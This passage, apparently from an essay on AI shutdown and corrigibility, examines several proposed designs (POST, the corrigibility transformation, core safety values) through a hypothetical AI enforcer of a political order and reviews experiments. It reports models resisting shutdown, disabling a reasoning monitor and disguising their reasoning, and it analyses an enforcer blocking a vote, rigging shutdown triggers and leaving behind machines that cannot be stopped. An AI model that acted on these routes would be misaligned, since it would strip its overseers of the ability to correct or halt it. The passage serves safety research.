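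The keyholders would therefore want a second signal to stop the handover immediately. But the enforcer would resist that signal if stopping early reduced its score from 40 to 10, so the founders would need another compensation term. With that term in place, the enforcer would have no reason to prepare for an immediate halt during the handover, for example by keeping its weapons in a safe state overnight.

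### Making readiness part of the order

The duty to prepare successors could instead go into the definition of the order, but it has to be a rule that the enforcer can break while it is still running. Counting years under lawful successors as years of the order isn't enough, because those years come after a press and v_N leaves them out. If the order requires successors to be ready at all times, and ends when they are not, preparation is worth 79.5 years and neglect is worth nothing. The enforcer then prepares, and the real average rises to 78.55 years if the successors are as good as they seem.

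The enforcer's human successors may not be ready to take over. The enforcer has a reason to meet the founders' standard of readiness, but no reason to care whether the successors would cope after a real shutdown. If the standard required 50,000 trained inspectors, it would train them only as well as the definition of "trained" required. Capable human forces could also rebel, so it might prefer successors who pass every examination but can't organise anything by themselves.

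Regular drills would be harder to fake. For one month a year, the enforcer would stand aside and let the human institutions run the order. As long as a drill doesn't count as a press, a collapse during one would shorten the order's life in the cases that v_N includes. Each forecast can be treated as a constant yearly risk of collapse: 1.25% under the enforcer, 10% under unprepared successors and about 1.4% under prepared ones. With a month's drill every year, the order would then last about 50 years with unprepared successors and, after subtracting the half year for preparation, about 78.6 years with prepared ones. The drills would therefore give the enforcer a reason to want competent successors for the sake of its normal goal.

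A month-long drill would not be exactly like a shutdown, since enemies would know that the enforcer was coming back. The enforcer could also frighten them into keeping quiet beforehand, or secretly help the human forces during the drill. Longer drills would be more realistic but also more dangerous. The founders would have to make the drills part of the order as well, or the enforcer would skip them. If the founders allowed lawful amendments, the enforcer would give up as much as 1.4 years of order to persuade the keyholders to abolish both the drills and the duty to prepare.

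## Designs that do without the compensation term

Readiness rules and drills are meant to restore reasons for acting that the compensation term has cancelled. Three recent designs leave the term out and give an agent other reasons not to fight shutdown. The designs are for agents in general, so the results below for an enforcer again come from applying their formulas to the running example. For each design, we check whether the enforcer maintains its halt channel, whether it gains by tying presses to crises, and whether it prepares a handover.

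### An agent that ignores how long it will run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines a lack of preference between two trajectories as choosing between them at random.

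Under POST, the enforcer has no preference between a short life and a long one, and no improvement to either, however large, creates one. If it instead valued the two equally, one extra day of order in either would make it prefer that one. The theorems showing that an agent nearly always wants to prevent or cause a button press assume that a small improvement is enough to create a preference, so they don't apply.

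Outside training, an agent hardly ever chooses between lengths directly, because almost any action leaves some chance of every length. Thornley proves that a POST agent that meets some further conditions, which competent agents should meet anyway, will follow a rule called Neutrality+. It chooses option *X* over option *Y* whenever

Σ *u*ₗ(*X*ₗ) > Σ *u*ₗ(*Y*ₗ).

The sum runs over every length *l* that has some probability under both options. *X*ₗ is what *X* leads to if the agent's life has length *l*, and *u*ₗ is the agent's utility function for lives of that length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. One condition of the proof is that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't accept a loss to change how likely each one is. For example, a customer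 who is happy with any flavour of ice cream won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks the flavour.

The designers give each length a fixed weight by choosing the scale of its *u*ₗ. For example, the enforcer could have just two lengths, one that ends with the coming vote, weighted 0.1, and one that doesn't, weighted 0.9.

The founders must then decide whether the enforcer's preferences should cover what happens to the order after shutdown. Thornley's worked examples list what the agent achieves at each step and stop at shutdown. That suits an agent that makes paperclips, but an order can outlast its enforcer. POST permits either choice, since it puts almost no limits on preferences between lives of the same length.

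| What the enforcer does | Years if no press | Years if press | Score, counting all years | Score, counting years before shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vote alone | 80 | 10 | 73 | 72 |
| Blocks the vote | 79 | 9 | 72 | 71.1 |
| Prepares a handover | 79.5 | 70 | 78.55 | 71.55 |
| Builds machines that never stop | 80 | 80 | 80 | 72 |

Whichever score is used, the enforcer does better by leaving the vote alone than by blocking it. If the score counts all years, the enforcer also has a reason to prepare a handover, which the compensation term removed. But it would score even higher by leaving behind an army of machines that never stop, so it would obey the keyholders' signal itself while its army kept running.

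Thornley expects an agent that wants helpers to copy itself, because copying is easy and preserves its neutrality, whereas training a different kind of agent is difficult and easy to notice. An enforcer that counted all years would have a strong reason to train a different kind of agent anyway. The founders could count later years only under lawful human successors, but they would then have to define those successors, as before.

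The halt channel gives a mixed result. Unlike a compensated agent, a POST agent still cares what happens if a press comes. If the founders made a full halt worth one year of order, then at a weight of 0.1 it would be worth 0.1 years to the enforcer. That is more than the 0.01 years of upkeep, so the enforcer would keep its machines stoppable.

A neutral enforcer would not maintain the receiver that picks up the keyholders' signal. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, with "never received" as one more possible length. Under that definition, maintaining the receiver would use up four days of order only to change the odds of different lengths, and a neutral agent never makes that trade.

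Thornley also concedes that these agents can manage the news. In one example, an agent earns $2 for its user in its first two steps. With probability 0.5, it will then earn nothing more and shut down at step 4. Otherwise it could earn another $3, but it will probably shut down first, at step 3. If the agent doesn't interfere, its average earnings given a shutdown at step 4 are $2.50. Building a robot that resists shutdown only in the profitable case raises that average to $3.33. Given a shutdown at step 3, the agent earns $2 either way, so it builds the robot.

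Thornley doubts that this will matter much in practice. The agent has to commit itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it will have no incentive to resist. Commitments use up resources, and the agent won't build the robot if it costs $1. The agent would also choose whichever method used the fewest resources, and this would probably be in plain view, so people could notice and shut the agent down. If that method happened to be hidden, the agent would most likely commit to shutting itself down after all but the best news, which Thornley considers fairly benign.

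These replies are weaker for an enforcer. A trigger that caused a press in every crisis would raise the enforcer's score from 73 to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, so the enforcer would give up as much as 20 years of a stable order to build one. An enforcer that shuts down after bad news would also shut down as an invasion begins. The point about visibility is stronger, since a neutral enforcer wouldn't use any resources to hide the trigger from the keyholders.

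A neutral agent can also be reckless. Thornley's example is an agent that steals $2 rather than earn $1, although the theft makes it almost certain to shut down before it can earn a further $100. The harsh rule in the earlier example has the same structure, because it makes the order last slightly longer with or without a press but makes a press far more likely. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down, retrain it and try again. That is reasonable for a program that manages a bank account, but keyholders could hardly switch off their only defence to retrain it.

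Thornley also discusses accidental resistance, such as a paperclip factory built on top of the off button, and recommends several independent buttons. Extra buttons wouldn't help against an enforcer that monitored political meetings to protect the order, because the keyholders would still have to meet and decide to press one.

### Paying an agent as if it had refused

The corrigibility transformation takes an existing goal and converts it into one that accepts changes, including shutdown. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Hudson builds it in four steps:

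1. For each action, predict the total future reward under the original goal. Make that prediction the agent's entire reward for the action, and pay it as soon as the agent chooses. The agent then has no stake in later rewards that a change of goal would take away.
2. Let the agent refuse any change without penalty. Every action now has two versions, one that refuses changes and one that accepts them.
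3. Pay the agent for either version what the refusing version would have earned.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The enforcer leaves the vote alone and accepts the result, because doing so is worth 80 + δ to it and blocking the vote is worth at most 79 + δ. It also has no reason to manage the news, because the prediction stays at 80 whether or not crises lead to a press. The prediction assumes that the enforcer refuses every shutdown, so it covers both stable orders and crises.

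The same assumption makes the enforcer fail the other two tests. A handover plan lowers the prediction from 80 to 79.5, and maintaining the halt channel lowers it to 79.99, so the enforcer does neither. The bonus doesn't help because it rewards the enforcer for being willing to accept a shutdown, not for being able to receive one. Hudson advises designers to make disrupting the update channel at least slightly disadvantageous for the agent, but here neglecting the channel saves resources.

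Hudson's theorems cover what the paper calls basic goals, which place no value on the agent having any particular goal. The goal of preserving an order defined as "enforced by a system loyal to this treaty" would not qualify. The proof that performance doesn't suffer also assumes that an action has the same results whatever the agent's goal. Where this assumption fails, Hudson expects corrigible agents to have the advantage, because people will cooperate with them more willingly. That may be true of citizens, but an enemy who knew that the enforcer would accept shutdown might put off disarming and campaign for a vote instead.

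The hardest assumption for an enforcer to meet is that refusing has no consequences. If refusing to obey a vote would set off a revolt, the prediction for leaving the vote alone falls to 75 years, as it did with do(no press), while blocking is still worth 79 years. The enforcer would therefore block the vote to avoid the consequences of refusing, even though it would have obeyed.

An extension covers new agents by adding a penalty to the original goal for creating agents that fail to accept changes or to pass that trait on. The penalty is larger than anything else the agent could gain. The agent can also refuse changes to the agents it creates, on the same terms as changes to itself. The method needs a list of forbidden actions, and Hudson suggests starting with the training of neural networks on incorrigible goals. This would stop an enforcer from training a disobedient robot army, however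 useful the army was, but not from letting the receivers on its existing robots fail or from arming a militia of human volunteers.

Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks in a grid world. Each agent had to cross two tiles that would shut it down 90% of the time unless it first pushed a button to disable them. One tile represented the designers' approved channel and the other an unapproved one. After 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89% to 92% of tests, about as often as the shutdown signal came. Under every other training method, the figure was below 10%. Agents that had no way to refuse usually disabled the approved channel instead.

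A second test used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would stop them if it detected the cheating. When the prompt told the models to avoid getting caught and explained how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time on average. A prompt that expressed the transformed goal cut this to 1%, and cut attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17% to 0.1%. However, that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the fall in disabling may show only that they followed instructions.

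### Ranking the off switch above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives instead of one. In descending order of weight, the agent should:

1. wait for human approval before acting;
2. leave the off switch as usable as it would be if the agent did nothing;
3. say only true things;
4. have little impact on the world;
5. do its task.

In Nayebi's design, the agent maximises a weighted sum of five objectives, with gaps between the weights so large that no success at the task can make up for violating a higher-weighted objective. Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, and that if the agent learns the objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on the errors. Any agent that this agent creates inherits the same objectives. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

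Requiring human approval is itself a problem for an enforcer. In Nayebi's model, the human can only allow a proposed action or turn the agent off. If approval required a consensus of the major powers, one of them could launch an invasion and then switch off the enforcer by withholding consent. If one official could approve everything, that person would command the world's only army.

The low-impact objective could stop the enforcer from enforcing anything. It penalises the average change an action is expected to cause, compared with doing nothing, across a list of measures that the designers choose. Suppose the order can last at most 100 years and the smallest change that counts is 0.01. Nayebi's condition then makes the weight on low impact more than 2 × 100 / 0.01 = 20,000 times the weight on the task. If stopping an invasion completely changes one measure out of ten, the penalty is 0.1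 × 20,000 = 2,000, against a gain of at most 100 years, so the enforcer would propose to do nothing.

The founders could shorten the list of measures. Nayebi spells out two: whether the agent can still reach a shutdown state and whether its objectives are unchanged. An enforcer could defeat an army without affecting either, but it could also flatten a city that way. The founders would need a list that excluded legitimate enforcement and covered everything else, which is close to writing out the whole order again.

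Even the objective that protects the off switch doesn't make the enforcer maintain it. The formula penalises any difference from doing nothing, in either direction, so repairing a switch that is about to fail incurs the full penalty, while letting it fail incurs none. Nayebi intends the objective to preserve access to the switch, not to maximise it, but preserving access sometimes requires repairing the switch.

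This enforcer would not manage the news, because its task objective counts outcomes with and without a press at their real probabilities. For the same reason, it would value a handover, which raises the order's real average from 73 years to 78.55. But training national armies changes the world about as much as disarming them does, so a broad low-impact objective would rule out the handover too.

Nayebi also considers agents that attackers have altered. No general procedure can decide whether such an agent will ever misbehave, because that procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Inspectors could check the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, but founders who want an order to last for centuries would have to keep repeating the check.

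### The price in performance

Thorstad argues that some technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make an agent safer by making it perform worse. Thorstad's example is POST. In a small grid game, an agent has two steps to collect coins, or five if it presses a button first. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A POST agent chooses between the short and long games at random, and would do so no matter how many coins the long game offered. Thorstad compares it to a tax-dodger who reasons that they will be better off not paying whether or not they are jailed, but forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

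Thornley answers a similar comparison, about a car owner who refuses to pay protection money. The owner's reasoning fails because he prefers an intact windscreen to a broken one, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but the people it works for may still care a great deal about how long it lives.

Making an enforcer neutral can shorten the order in two ways. An enforcer without any safeguard blocks the vote, for an expected 79 years of order, while a neutral one leaves the vote alone, and the order lasts 73 years on average. The founders have accepted that six-year loss in order to have a lawful off switch. But a neutral enforcer with these weights would also choose harsh rule without a handover plan, under which the order lasts an actual average of 17 years, over mild rule without one, under which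 it lasts 72, and nobody wanted that 55-year loss.

Thorstad doesn't claim that every solution sacrifices as much, and Hudson proves that the corrigibility transformation doesn't reduce performance before someone requests a change. But the proof doesn't cover what happens after the request, which is when an enforcer that neglects the handover does damage. Nayebi's design could leave the enforcer nearly useless to the founders.

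Thorstad suspects that such sacrifices may not be worthwhile, because there is little evidence that dangerous agents would resist shutdown. That doubt applies less to an enforcer with one overriding goal.

### What trained models do

Compensation is also limited in practice because it requires someone to read U_N and U_S, calculate the agent's expectations from them, and add a term. Developers train today's AI models by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's behaviour earns high reward, so whatever goals result are spread through those numbers rather than written as a utility function. Thornley points out that Armstrong and Holtman each specify a utility function but give no method for instilling it. Developers could add compensation to the training rewards, but a model can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards, and nobody can yet reliably check which goal it has learned.

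POST is partly an attempt to rely on behaviour alone. The trainers give an agent less reward when it keeps choosing the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents this way in coin-collecting grids. They scored each agent on how evenly it spread its choices over the available lengths, and on how many coins it collected compared with the most it could have collected in that length. If the lengths were two and five steps, for example, an agent would get the top score for evenness by choosing each half the time. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores. Training can therefore produce the pattern in tiny worlds, but an agent that learned to run a police force would have far more opportunity to lose it.

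Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad also reviews, tested whether thirteen leading language models obey shutdown requests. They gave each model a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%.

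Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) then clarified the instructions further. The three leading models they tested stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions explained that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. The models also stopped resisting when told the reason for the shutdown, even though it was that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that they were trying to finish an assigned task, not to survive. The distinction would matter less for an enforcer, because its assigned task never ends.

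In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published a larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents working on software and observed what a model did next. The 63,000 tests combined 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six wordings of the request, ten positions in each recording and seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 3.6% of the tests drawn from Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% of those from SWE-chat (a set of real developers' sessions) and 0.8% of those from SWE-bench Verified.

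The researchers also ran smaller tests without signatures and planted false requests in files that the models read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
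| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, Gemini obeyed most false requests as well as most genuine ones, while Qwen ignored every false request but also nearly half of the genuine ones. An enforcer unsure whether its signal was genuine would likewise risk either obeying rebels or ignoring keyholders. Signatures reduced the problem but did not remove it. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it, because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

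These tests begin when the shutdown request arrives, whereas utility indifference mainly concerns what an agent does before then. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would count as fully compliant. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, not goals acquired in training. All the tasks were software work, so no model had an order to preserve, a vote to influence or an army to use.
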